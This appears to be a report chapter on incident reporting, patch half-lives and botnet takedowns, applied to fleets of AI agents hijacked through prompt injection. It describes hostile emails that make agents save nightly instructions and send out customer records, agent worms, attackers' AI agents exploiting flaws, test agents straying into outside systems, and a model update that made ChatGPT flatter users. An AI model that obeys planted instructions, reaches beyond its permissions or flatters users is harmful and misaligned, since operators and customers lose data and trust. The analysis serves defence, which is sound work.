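NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, separates three activities that people often confuse. Companies share information continually so that others can avoid the same problem. They report an incident to an authority after it happens. They respond by containing the damage, and an organisation that has to report incidents may still be unable to contain them.

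The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs a channel through which its members share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The forum plays no part in mandatory reporting. Developers also publish some findings. Malpedia, a library of cyber threats hosted by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, indexes Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse under 37 group labels, so investigators elsewhere can connect their own cases to those groups.

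Company policies on incidents have been uneven. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, although the company regularly published misuse reports and had promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections.

In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask AI developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance covers near misses as well as "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that breach the operator's controls. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

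This definition leaves out much of what could go wrong in an ordinary fleet. The guidance treats actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection as instructed, so if one email hijacked 10,000 agents, that would not by itself be a control incident. It could still count as a cybersecurity incident under other rules. But a company that based its reporting only on the new definition might miss the hijacking, and an agency collecting those reports would get a poor picture of correlated compromise.

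Sources also disagree on how soon a company should report an incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require AI providers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response. The workshop slides warn against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. A brief first notice followed by a full report would address both concerns. The early notice is especially valuable for a shared weakness, since other operators may have only hours to act.

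Researchers at Princeton University recommend an incident-reporting system modelled on the one in American aviation, which collects reports anonymously and in a standard form. Anonymity would encourage companies to report, but investigators need to know which model, framework and add-ons an agent used to spot a common cause. A report could include these details without naming the company.

US government efforts in 2026 dealt more with cyberattacks on essential services than with records of agents' behaviour. In July, Claims Journal reported on plans to have AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes,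 *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026, relaying Reuters).

The task force was still discussing how to encourage reporting of such attacks, so there was no sign of a general duty to report them. A 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats was also close to expiring. The task force did not include CISA, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said this could make it harder to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

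### Objections to central monitoring

Sending every agent's records to one place could overcome divided visibility, but it would put private emails, medical questions and trade secrets from thousands of organisations in a single store. Stanley notes that even inside a single company, privacy rules can limit how much of a conversation staff may keep.

Central monitoring would create another shared weakness. Yang and colleagues list an attacker who controls the monitoring system as one possible threat. Such an attacker could hide a compromise from every operator that relied on the system. If the system could also shut agents down, the attacker could stop them all.

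Competitors also have reasons for concern. A model provider that analyses its customers' traffic for attacks can also learn which of their products are growing, and it may sell a rival product. The owner of a dominant registry could charge high fees or delay approval for competitors. If major websites admitted only registered agents, small developers would have to accept the registry owner's terms.

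One way to avoid having a registry owner is to use decentralised identifiers, a 2022 web standard that doesn't depend on a central registry, as astral100 recommends in a public comment to NIST. But if anyone can create an identifier, an attacker can create 10,000 of them. NIST's approach of tying each identifier to a known operator makes this harder, but whoever verifies the operators gains some of the power that critics worry about. Having several competing verifiers would at least let a developer use a different one.

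Companies can protect privacy by sharing indicators instead of transcripts. An indicator is a specific sign of an attack, such as an internet address, the version of a malicious add-on or a digital fingerprint of a hostile text. After the Salesloft Drift thefts, Google's list of suspicious addresses let customers search their own logs without sending them to anyone. But indicators go out of date. An attacker can move to a new address, and an exact fingerprint stops matching if one letter of the text changes, which may happen as an agent worm spreads. The main limitation is that nobody can share an indicator until someone has noticed the attack.

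Pooling averages across companies could help detect attacks that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose 200 companies run five agents each, and an attack raises every agent's traffic by the same 0.3 standard deviations as before. In one company's average, this rise is 0.67 standard errors, far too little to notice. In the average over all 1,000 agents, it is 9.5 standard errors if the agents' noise is independent. The companies can calculate this overall average by sharing one number each per hour. A cryptographic technique called secure aggregation can hide each company's number and reveal only the total.

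The companies would have to measure the same thing in the same way, and shared noise would weaken the test just as it does within a fleet. A dishonest member could do little to hide an attack, since reporting zero requests would lower the average by only about 0.1. That member could cause a false alarm by reporting an enormous number, but the group could prevent this by capping each company's figure.

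## Patching many installations quickly

After someone notices an attack on a shared flaw, developers can often write a fix within days, but each installation stays vulnerable until it is patched. The damage therefore depends on how many installations are still vulnerable when attacks arrive.

### The half-life of a flaw

One measure of patching speed is the half-life, h, which is the time owners take to patch half of the installations that are still vulnerable. If the half-life stays constant, the share still vulnerable after a time t is

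share = 2^(−t/h).

If a flaw affects 40,000 installations and the number still vulnerable has a half-life of 20 days, about 36,000 (90%) are still vulnerable on day 3, compared with 5,000 if the half-life is one day.

| Half-life | Vulnerable after 4 hours | Vulnerable after 3 days | Vulnerable after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 40,000 | 36,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 day | 36,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
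| 1 hour | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

The share of installations still vulnerable when the attack comes depends only on the ratio of t, the time attackers take, to h, the half-life of unpatched installations. If owners cut the half-life from 20 days to one, but attackers cut their time from three days to four hours, about 36,000 installations are still vulnerable.

Real half-lives also lengthen over time because the most attentive owners patch first, leaving a growing share who patch slowly or never.

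### Code Red, Slapper and Heartbleed

Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the Code Red worm about a month before the worm spread. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* that the worm still infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. They then tested samples of the infected computers each day for the patch. Despite heavy news coverage, the patched share rose from about a third to about two thirds only after the worm started spreading again on 1 August. Most victims were home users and small businesses, few of whom would have had staff to install patches. Moore and colleagues concluded that stopping worms would take more than patching.

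For *Security Holes . . . Who Cares?*, Rescorla (2003) repeatedly tested a sample of servers after serious flaws were announced in July 2002 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. More than two thirds were still vulnerable after two weeks, which implies a half-life of at least 24 days. Posting as Ekr in *AV/FW Adoption Sudies*, Rescorla later added that about 60% had patched by day 25, but progress then stopped until the Slapper worm began exploiting the flaws around day 45. The worm persuaded only a minority of the remaining owners to act, since a third of the servers were still vulnerable two weeks after it was announced, according to *Due Diligence?*, ekr's summary on Slashdot.

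Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw, let anyone read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The OpenSSL developers announced it and released a fix on 7 April 2014. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned the internet on four consecutive days, starting on 10 April, and saw the number of vulnerable servers fall from 1,762,470 to 1,465,879, a half-life of about 11 days. The decline slowed from 9% on the first day to 6% on the second and 2% on the third, which lengthened the half-life from about 7 days to 29. The 2% fall came over a weekend, which may explain part of the slowdown.

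The largest websites patched much faster. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable, and only five still were 22 hours after the announcement. A few, including Google, had fixed their servers before the announcement. The researchers saw the first attack on the networks they monitored about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. Most of the vulnerable top sites had been patched by about then, but about two million other servers were still vulnerable a day later.

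Among the million most popular sites, 11.5% of those offering encrypted connections were vulnerable on 9 April. That share fell to 3.1% by 4 June, with little progress after the first two weeks. The scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, so the true shares were slightly higher.

More than half of the vulnerable servers were on just ten networks, mostly those of hosting companies. On 22 and 23 April, a few of these companies patched their machines, and the vulnerable share of all servers with encrypted connections fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in 24 hours. A population controlled by a few capable organisations can recover quickly once those organisations act. But patching didn't undo earlier thefts. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% patched within a month, but only 10% replaced the certificates whose keys might have leaked.

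### Warning the remaining owners

Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether warnings would help. They collected contact addresses for the networks behind about 150,000 vulnerable servers, leaving out devices such as printers and firewalls, which often had no fix. They randomly divided the contacts into two groups and emailed one on 28 April and the other on 7 May.

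After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts who had been warned had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of those who hadn't. If these were shares of servers, the warning would have cut the half-life from about 18 days to 11, but the shares of servers may have been lower because a contact could have patched only some of its servers. The second group caught up once it was warned, and both levelled off at around 57%. The emails made some owners act sooner, but more than 40% of contacts had still patched nothing.

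All 17 contacts who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed, so ignorance doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The most common reasons they gave for servers remaining vulnerable were that they didn't control them directly or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is small and the respondents were probably diligent, but both reasons would also apply to agents, and a company can't patch an agent that is missing from its inventory.

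Researchers later varied the wording and route of such warnings, for other kinds of flaw. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best, better than warnings passed through national computer-emergency teams. But Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues point out in *Didn't You Hear Me?* that most systems stayed unpatched in these early trials. They ran a trial on more than 24,000 website domains to find out why. Spam filters stopped some messages. Some recipients didn't trust the messages, and others knew about the problem but put off fixing it. Phone calls and social media messages were no more promising than email.

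The worst case for patching is an installation whose owner nobody can reach. The Conficker worm spread from November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Defenders redirected the infected computers to a sinkhole, a server that cut them off from the attackers and recorded which ones were still infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these records to compare clean-up across countries. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years, and the infection declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP, an old version that many of the victims ran. National centres set up to help people clean infected computers had no visible effect. Countries' technological development and use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between them.

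Some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because the sinkhole had made it harmless, so the study may understate what clean-up campaigns can do against an active threat. But the owners of infected machines resemble people who run a personal agent on a rented server and forget about it. Automatic updates don't depend on such owners reading a warning, but the developer has to build them in before the flaw appears.

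### Attackers with agents of their own

AI agents have reduced the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Attacks in 2026 on PaperCut, a program that companies and schools use to manage printing, show how fast agents can exploit a flaw in many installations, although PaperCut isn't agent software. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws when the company announced the problem on 27 August. Four days later, someone used the advisory and the patch to develop a new attack.

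The table combines the company's patch log, from PaperCut (2026), with the timeline published by the monitoring company GreyNoise.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | PaperCut | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | First emergency patch | |
| 28 August, 10:42 | Second emergency patch | |
| 31 August, 14:45 | | Downloads the advisory and the program before and after patching |
| 31 August, 18:40 | | Runs commands on a first victim's server |
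| 1 September, 08:22 | Third emergency patch | |
| 1 September, 08:30 | | Launches hundreds of AI agents |
| 2 September, 15:46 | | Breaks into the last known servers |
| 10 September, 04:00 | Fully tested release | |

An attacker can locate a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer changed. The PaperCut attacker started with an empty workspace and had a real victim just under four hours later. After the launch, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 compromised installations at 395 identified organisations.

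The launch came 4.7 days after the first patch. With a half-life of 20 days, 85% of installations would still have been vulnerable, compared with 4% for a half-life of one day. PaperCut's actual half-life is unknown, and owners who installed the first patch weren't necessarily safe. SC Media's *PaperCut issues emergency patches for actively exploited critical vulnerability* explains that the company released the second patch after working with outside researchers to close ways around the first. Beazley Security (2026) notes that CISA confirmed active exploitation on 31 August, the same day the attacker started work.

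The agents collected credentials at 280 of the installations but gained full control of the internal network at only 12, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*. A web firewall stopped them at one target. PaperCut had told customers on the first day to block access from untrusted addresses, which owners could do without waiting for a working patch.

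The emergency patches also kept the version number of the program they replaced, so PaperCut's own security notice couldn't distinguish patched servers from unpatched ones. An operator tracking thousands of agents by version number would have the same problem.

Agents can also find zero-days, which are flaws that have no patch. In September 2026 Amazon's security team found an attacker's server, which it links to China with moderate confidence. The server was open to the internet and held a full record of a campaign by AI agents against universities in East Asia. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agents found that one field in the upload form of MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, let them write files where they shouldn't. They were writing files on the server running MONAI Label about 11 minutes after they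 began mapping the program.

That figure covers the agents' one successful discovery. They had also spent 16 hours failing to break into a database and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server without success. But the attacker was able to reuse the flaw to break into a second university (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). MONAI Label's developers fixed the flaw after Amazon contacted them. CISA gave US federal agencies until 26 November to patch, eleven weeks after the campaign began. Faster patching can limit the number of later victims, but it can't protect the first victims of a zero-day, because every installation is vulnerable when the attack begins.

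Even without AI, attackers can exploit a flaw before defenders patch it. According to posts by Moses, who heads security at an Amazon division, Amazon's sensors recorded attacks on a 2025 flaw called React2Shell within hours of its announcement, and an attempt to exploit another flaw, PHP2Shell, four days before its announcement in October 2026. Defenders sometimes act first, as in a May 2026 case described in CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, where Google warned a vendor before a criminal group could begin a planned mass attack.

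Old flaws remain easier to exploit than new ones. Sabin (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that when AI companies' test agents strayed into outside systems, they mostly used leaked keys and other long-known weaknesses. Patching known flaws therefore removes many of the easiest targets, even if it can't stop an agent that finds a new flaw.

### Frameworks, hosted models and downloaded weights

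An agent combines ordinary software with a model, and the two need different repairs. How quickly a repair reaches every agent depends on who has to act.

To fix a flaw in the framework, each owner has to install a new version from the developer, as with Heartbleed. OpenClaw's developers fixed their code quickly but had no way to patch everyone's installation, so the half-life depended on thousands of separate owners. A company that runs its whole fleet from one central system could update it in hours, as the hosting companies did in 2014.

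A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so when the provider changes the model, every agent that calls it gets the change with its next request, and the owners don't have to do anything. The provider can also change the filters that inspect text going into or out of the model. This is usually quicker than changing the model, because blocking a known attack doesn't require retraining. The provider might block the text of a hostile email the same day and train the model to resist similar ones later.

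Some agents miss even these repairs. Providers often let customers choose a fixed version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. Agents on an old version keep its weaknesses until their owner switches or the provider retires it. Other cloud companies may host the same model and update it on their own schedule.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, which are the numbers that training produces. A developer that discovers a weakness can publish better weights, but it can't change or delete the copies that people already have. Some of those copies are built into other products, often after further training, and the users of those products may not know which model they are based on.

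DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted the planted message in Reflection's tests better than V4 Flash did, but its release did not protect agents still running the older model. Their operators could switch models, which may require retesting each agent's whole job. They could instead protect the old model with a standing instruction to ignore planted commands, but they would still have to add it to every agent.

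### Why a model update rarely removes an attack

The OpenSSL developers fixed Heartbleed with a simple length check. An attacker could send a short message with a much larger stated length, and the server would fill out its reply to that length with data from its own memory. The corrected program compares the stated length with the actual one and discards the message if the stated length is too large. This blocks every attack that depends on the false length, whatever else the message contains.

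Prompt injection has no equivalent check, because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Training a model to resist attacks changes its probabilities across many possible texts, and an attacker can look for wording where the training had little effect. The model must also keep following legitimate instructions, some of which look much like attacks.

An update that only lowers an attack's success rate still helps. Suppose it cuts the rate from 10% to 1% per attempt. If attackers send one email to each of 10,000 agents, the expected number of compromised agents falls from 1,000 to 100. But an attacker who needs only one success can try more often. If attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 7 attempts before the update and within 69 after it. Software can easily make 69 attempts, so the operator also has to limit or detect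 repeated attempts.

Claude Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks was similarly partial, and new attacks may work better than those in the set. Operators should therefore be wary of marking a prompt-injection flaw as "patched", as they would a server updated to fix Heartbleed, and should keep the limits on what the agent can do even after the update.

### When the update is the failure

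A system that can repair every agent within an hour can also break them all that quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of rules for detecting attacks on Windows computers. The rules referred to a 21st input value, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but many crashed computers couldn't stay running long enough to download a correction. Staff had to delete the file from them by hand, which took days at some organisations.

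The computers had different owners, jobs and locations, but they crashed together because they all accepted updates from one supplier. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages and let customers delay them, but it sent rule files to everyone at once because the rules must be updated quickly to catch new attacks. Similarly, an agent provider's filters and standing instructions look like minor settings, and the provider wants to change them quickly, but a mistake in either could stop every agent from working or remove a safeguard from all of them.

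The CrowdStrike failure involved no attacker, but an attacker who controls an update channel can reach just as many computers. Attackers did this on a smaller scale with the malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026. Users with automatic updates were more exposed to them than users who updated slowly, the opposite of what happened with PaperCut.

### Staged release and rollback

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few installations first. Suppose an operator with 40,000 agents updates 400, waits four hours, updates 3,600 more, waits eight hours, and then updates the rest. If the update stops agents from working, the operator loses 400 agents instead of 40,000.

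The cost is that most agents stay vulnerable for another 12 hours. An average of about 37,000 are still waiting for the patch during that time. Whether the delay is worth it depends on the chance of a bad update compared with the chance of an attack:

- If one update in 200 would break every agent, and the first group always reveals the problem, staging prevents an average of about 200 outages per update.
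- For a routine patch, the chance of a mass attack in those 12 hours might be 0.1%. The delay then costs an average of 37 compromised agents, so staging is worthwhile even if a compromise does five times as much harm as an outage.
- If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the chance might be 20%. The delay then costs an average of about 7,400 compromised agents, and the operator should shorten the stages or skip them.

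A first group of 400 agents won't reveal every problem. If an update breaks one agent in 100, there is a 98% chance that at least one agent in the group will fail, but the chance drops to 33% if it breaks one in 1,000. Choosing agents with different tools, frameworks and operating systems makes it easier to catch faults that affect only one kind of agent. Staging can't catch a malicious update that stays inactive until everyone has installed it, but it would have helped with LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both sets of malicious releases within three hours, so a user who always waited a day before installing a new version would have avoided them.

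When an update fails, an operator can roll back to the previous version, which is easiest for a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model behind ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Three days later it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, and users didn't have to install anything. Rolling back a framework requires every installation to be working well enough to accept the old version, and the Windows computers that crashed in 2024 weren't working well enough to do so. Operators can prepare by keeping the last working version on each machine, along with a small separate program that can restore it.

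Rolling back a security update also reopens the flaw it fixed. PaperCut's early patches broke SAML, a common way of logging in, and the company didn't repair it until the third patch, four days after the second. Until then, customers who relied on SAML had to choose between a patched server that staff might not be able to log in to and a vulnerable one. Blocking access from outside addresses gave them some protection whichever version they ran. An agent operator could similarly switch off the tool an attack needs until a working update arrives, though its agents couldn't do work that depends on that tool.

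## Botnet takedowns and what carries over to hijacked agents

A patch closes the flaw that let an attacker in, but it doesn't necessarily free a machine the attacker already controls. Police and security companies have long freed ordinary computers in bulk, mostly from botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices run by one controller. They can seize the servers that send commands, redirect the devices to a server that defenders control (a sinkhole), remove the malware remotely or arrest the operators. Most operations combine several methods.

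### How an operator controls a botnet

In a centrally controlled botnet such as Aisuru, which hijacks cameras, routers and similar devices, every device receives commands from the operator's servers. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes how an infected device looks up a domain name whose public record contains the disguised addresses of the control servers. The device connects to one of them, agrees on an encryption key and waits for a command. An attack command gives the target, method and duration, and the devices then flood the target with traffic in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Almost all of Aisuru's attacks (98%) lasted 60 seconds, a common length when operators sell attacks to customers.

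A peer-to-peer botnet doesn't need a control server. Each device keeps a list of other infected devices, called peers, and exchanges orders with them. The operator gives an order to a few devices, and it spreads to the rest. Operators often sign their orders digitally so that nobody else can take over the botnet.

### Seizing the control servers

On 19 March 2026, American investigators used court warrants to seize domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure behind the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The four had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The botnets had issued more than 300,000 attack commands, and some attacks reached a record 30 terabits per second. Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators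 at the same time.

Private companies supplied much of the intelligence, and some were hosting the botnets' servers on their own networks. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* notes that investigators targeted KimWolf control servers rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean.

Bitsight recorded about 1,559 Aisuru attack commands a day in the three weeks before the seizure. The recorded number fell to zero overnight and stayed there for almost four weeks, but Bitsight had also lost its connection to the control servers, so it may have missed some commands. After it regained access on 15 April, it recorded an average of 521 a day, about a third of the earlier rate.

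The operators had tried to rebuild immediately. In the week of 24 March, Bitsight saw 123 new control-server addresses. The registrar suspended the domain that the devices used to find their servers. When Aisuru came back, it used a new domain and usually ran on one server at a time.

The seizure removed the servers but left the devices as vulnerable as before. KimWolf mainly infects Android TV boxes, some of which come with a debugging feature that lets anyone on the local network install software without a password. Its operators reached these networks through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections. The security company Synthient publicly disclosed this weakness on 2 January, which slowed KimWolf somewhat. But KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a cybercrime news site, reports that several rival botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices. So even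 if a botnet never recovers from a takedown, a competitor may take over its devices.

KimWolf's developers had also prepared for seizures. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version that looks up its control servers in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies of the record, so investigators have no registrar they can serve with an order. If the lookup fails, the malware tries a hidden address on the Tor network.

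Unit 42 discovered the rebuilt version of KimWolf on 3 February, six weeks before the March seizure, although CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* didn't appear until August. The developers were responding to two earlier takedowns in December 2025. Bitsight's count covers only Aisuru, so it doesn't show how much the March seizure set back KimWolf.

### Coordinating a sinkhole against Conficker

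Computers infected with Conficker, the worm whose clean-up was still unfinished after six years, calculated a new list of 250 domain names each day and tried to contact them, rather than relying on a fixed domain. The worm's author could do the same calculation, register one of the names and wait for the computers to connect. Researchers also worked out the calculation, so they could register the names first and point them at a sinkhole.

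They had reason to hurry. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* recounts that internet providers had shut down the servers behind Srizbi weeks earlier, and that this spam botnet had a similar fallback that could revive it.

At first, a small company called Support Intelligence registered 500 domain names a day, largely at its own expense. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, describes how this grew into the Conficker Working Group. On 3 February 2009, researchers and the FBI met in Atlanta with ICANN, which coordinates the domain-name system, and with registries, which run endings such as .com. The registries agreed to block the names themselves, and ICANN agreed to handle the contract waivers this required.

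On 20 February the group learned of a new version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings. Blocking 99.9% of them would still leave 50 names a day through which the author might reach some of the computers. Some national registries refused to block anything without a court order, and even a one-day delay mattered because the list changed daily.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), based on interviews with 15 members, reports that nearly a million computers received the new version despite the group's efforts. The members still considered keeping the author from using the botnet their biggest success. Their biggest failure, in their view, was leaving the computers infected, and about seven million still were in October 2009. They couldn't send a removal program through the sinkhole because Conficker accepted only software signed with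 its author's secret key.

Piscitello concludes that blocking domain names doesn't scale, since a malware author can add names to the list more easily than defenders can recruit another registry. ICANN later set up a fast procedure for granting contract waivers, so that registries would not have to negotiate them during the next emergency.

### A sinkhole without a control server

Sality had infected Windows computers since 2003 and had no central server to seize. Its operator used it to install other malware, which for the last eight years was mainly a program that replaces any cryptocurrency address a victim copies with one of the operator's. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company and its partners cut off the operator on 31 August 2026.

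Every infected computer kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach from the internet. Every 40 minutes it checked whether they were still online, and it eventually dropped those that didn't answer. Sality verified the signatures on the software it received but not the identity of its peers, so any machine that answered correctly could join. Defenders used this weakness in three steps:

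1. They manipulated the checks so that infected computers discarded the real super peers from their lists, starting with the super peers' own lists.
2. They put the addresses of their sinkholes in the emptied lists.
3. They waited for computers behind firewalls, which they couldn't contact directly, to call a sinkhole during a routine check. The sinkhole then emptied those computers' lists too.

Authorities also seized domains in the United States and acted against others in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Otherwise, infected computers could have kept downloading malware from addresses they had already received.

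The operation isolated more than 15,000 computers. CircleID reports that Europol put Sality's peak at up to one million machines, and that investigators linked more than 11 million internet addresses to Sality over its lifetime.

The operator will find it hard to recover, because Sality spreads by attaching itself to other programs and has no good way to update its own code. But malware that Sality had already installed is still active. The program that replaces cryptocurrency addresses runs without further commands, so it can presumably keep diverting payments until someone removes it. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to notify victims.

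### Removing QakBot from its victims' computers

Criminals used QakBot to get into Windows computers, often to install ransomware. In August 2023 the FBI gained access to the botnet's control system. From 25 August it redirected QakBot's traffic through its own servers, as a sinkhole does, but these servers also sent infected computers a command to download a program that uninstalled the malware. The operation also seized more than 50 servers and $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

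Investigators identified more than 700,000 infected computers, but KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that the FBI had removed the malware from tens of thousands. The larger figure counts infections over the previous year, so many of those computers may no longer have been infected or online.

The uninstaller left any other malware in place, so a computer on which QakBot had already installed another criminal's software remained compromised. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the uninstaller also didn't read or change the owners' information.

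The department would not say whether it had arrested anyone. Dark Reading's *Sprawling Qakbot Malware Takedown Spans 700,000 Infected Machines* (2023) predicted that QakBot might not be gone for good. In December 2023, Microsoft reported new phishing emails carrying an updated version. The FBI had cleaned infected computers, but the developers still had the code and could look for new victims.

### Arresting an alleged operator

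On 20 May 2026 Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running KimWolf. They had searched his home and taken devices on 19 March, the day of the server seizures. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that investigators linked him to the botnet through internet addresses, account details, payment records and messages. American prosecutors charged him with aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries up to ten years in prison. Canada later extradited him to the United States.

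KimWolf kept running, and by 5 June it was scanning victims' local networks for more devices. On 7 July Bitsight recorded it trying to install new software on them. Aisuru had tried to install the same software a week earlier through the same relay server. CyberScoop notes that the people behind KimWolf's newest version may be its earlier operators or newcomers using its name.

An arrest can deter others and produce evidence about accomplices, but it leaves the infected devices unchanged. Anyone else who has the code and the server passwords can keep running the botnet.

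### Who may change other people's machines

In most countries it is a crime to alter someone else's computer without permission, even to delete malware. Takedowns therefore need a legal basis, which varies among the four methods. A registrar or cloud company can often act under its contract with the customer. When the FBI and others acted against the NetNut proxy network in July 2026, Google disabled accounts that NetNut used to control malware, because that use broke its terms of service. Police usually need a warrant to seize a server from an unwilling owner.

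Removing malware from victims' computers is harder to justify, because the victims have done nothing wrong. For QakBot, the FBI got court approval to send the uninstaller. American judges can normally authorise searches only in their own district, but since 2016 a federal rule has let one judge approve remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but may do so afterwards.

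Critics of remote removal have three main objections:

- Consent. Owners don't get to refuse, and some may want to preserve the malware as evidence or clean the computer themselves.
- Damage. Nobody can test an uninstaller on every kind of computer it will reach. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 crashed computers whose owners had agreed to receive it. A mistake by the police could hit hospitals and factories that had never agreed to the risk.
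- Jurisdiction. More than two thirds of the computers in the QakBot count were outside the United States, where an American judge has no authority. Six European countries took part in the operation, but a botnet's victims can be anywhere.

The reply to the first objection is that the owner has already lost control to a criminal, and that an infected computer also harms other people. This argument is convincing when the change is small and removes only the criminal's program. It is weaker when the change could affect the owner's work, because the police can't ask thousands of people which risks they would accept. International cooperation reduces the jurisdiction problem but doesn't solve it for victims in countries that didn't take part.

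Sality raises the same questions. CrowdStrike changed peer lists on thousands of victims' computers. Neither CrowdStrike nor the Justice Department explained the legal authority for this in its account of the operation. Changing the lists was a much smaller step than uninstalling the malware, and it affected only data that Sality itself had created.

### Where defenders can cut off a hijacked agent

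Suppose 10,000 sales agents run on one provider's model, and a hostile email has hijacked 300 of them. The email made each one save an instruction to check the attacker's web page every night for new commands and to send the day's customer records to the attacker's mailbox. Defenders could intervene at several points.

| Cut-off point | Who can act | Effect on the 300 hijacked agents | Effect on legitimate work |
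|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's web page | Web host or domain registrar | They get no new orders but can still follow old ones | None |
| Attacker's mailbox | Email provider | The records no longer reach the attacker | None |
| Database tokens | Database provider or each office | They can't read customer records | The 300 agents can't do their normal job |
| Agents' accounts | Agent platform or each office | They stop | The 300 agents stop |
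| Hosted model | Model provider | They stop | The other 9,700 agents stop too, if the provider turns off the whole model |

The web page has the same role as a botnet's control server, so defenders can seize or sinkhole it in the same way. A defender who took over the page's domain could serve an empty page and record which agents visited. The mailbox is also an easy target, because defenders can close it without first finding the hijacked agents.

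Tokens, accounts and hosted models give defenders options they seldom have against a TV box. The hosted model is especially useful because an agent can't act without it. If the provider can identify the 300 agents, it can refuse their requests within minutes, wherever they run.

But the provider may not be able to identify the hijacked agents accurately. Suppose it serves a million agents, 300 of which are hijacked, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags one healthy agent in 1,000. The provider would suspend 285 hijacked agents and about 1,000 healthy ones. Blocking only the risky action, such as sending customer records outside the company, would let the healthy agents continue most of their work.

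Google's action against NetNut is an imperfect precedent for such suspensions. Google disabled accounts that belonged to the network it was trying to stop, whereas the owners of hijacked agents are victims. A provider's terms may still let it suspend their accounts, but this would interrupt the business of customers who had broken no rules.

A cut-off at one provider may also fail if the agent can switch to another. Operators can set up gateways such as LiteLLM to send requests to a second company's model when the first is unavailable. This fallback, useful during an outage, could also keep hijacked agents working during a takedown.

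If the owner runs downloaded weights on a private machine, no provider can switch the model off. Other companies can still limit what the agent does if it needs an email account, tokens or outside tools, and a cloud host can disconnect a rented server. But if an agent has been told to corrupt files on its owner's computer and needs no outside service to do so, only the owner can stop it.

### Instructions that remain after the cut-off

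Most hijacked devices do little harm until the operator sends an order, but a hijacked agent may need no further orders after the message that hijacks it. If the hostile email had contained the whole task, with no web page to visit, defenders would have had no control server to seize and nothing to redirect to a sinkhole. An agent worm can also spread without a controller, so an arrest wouldn't stop it.

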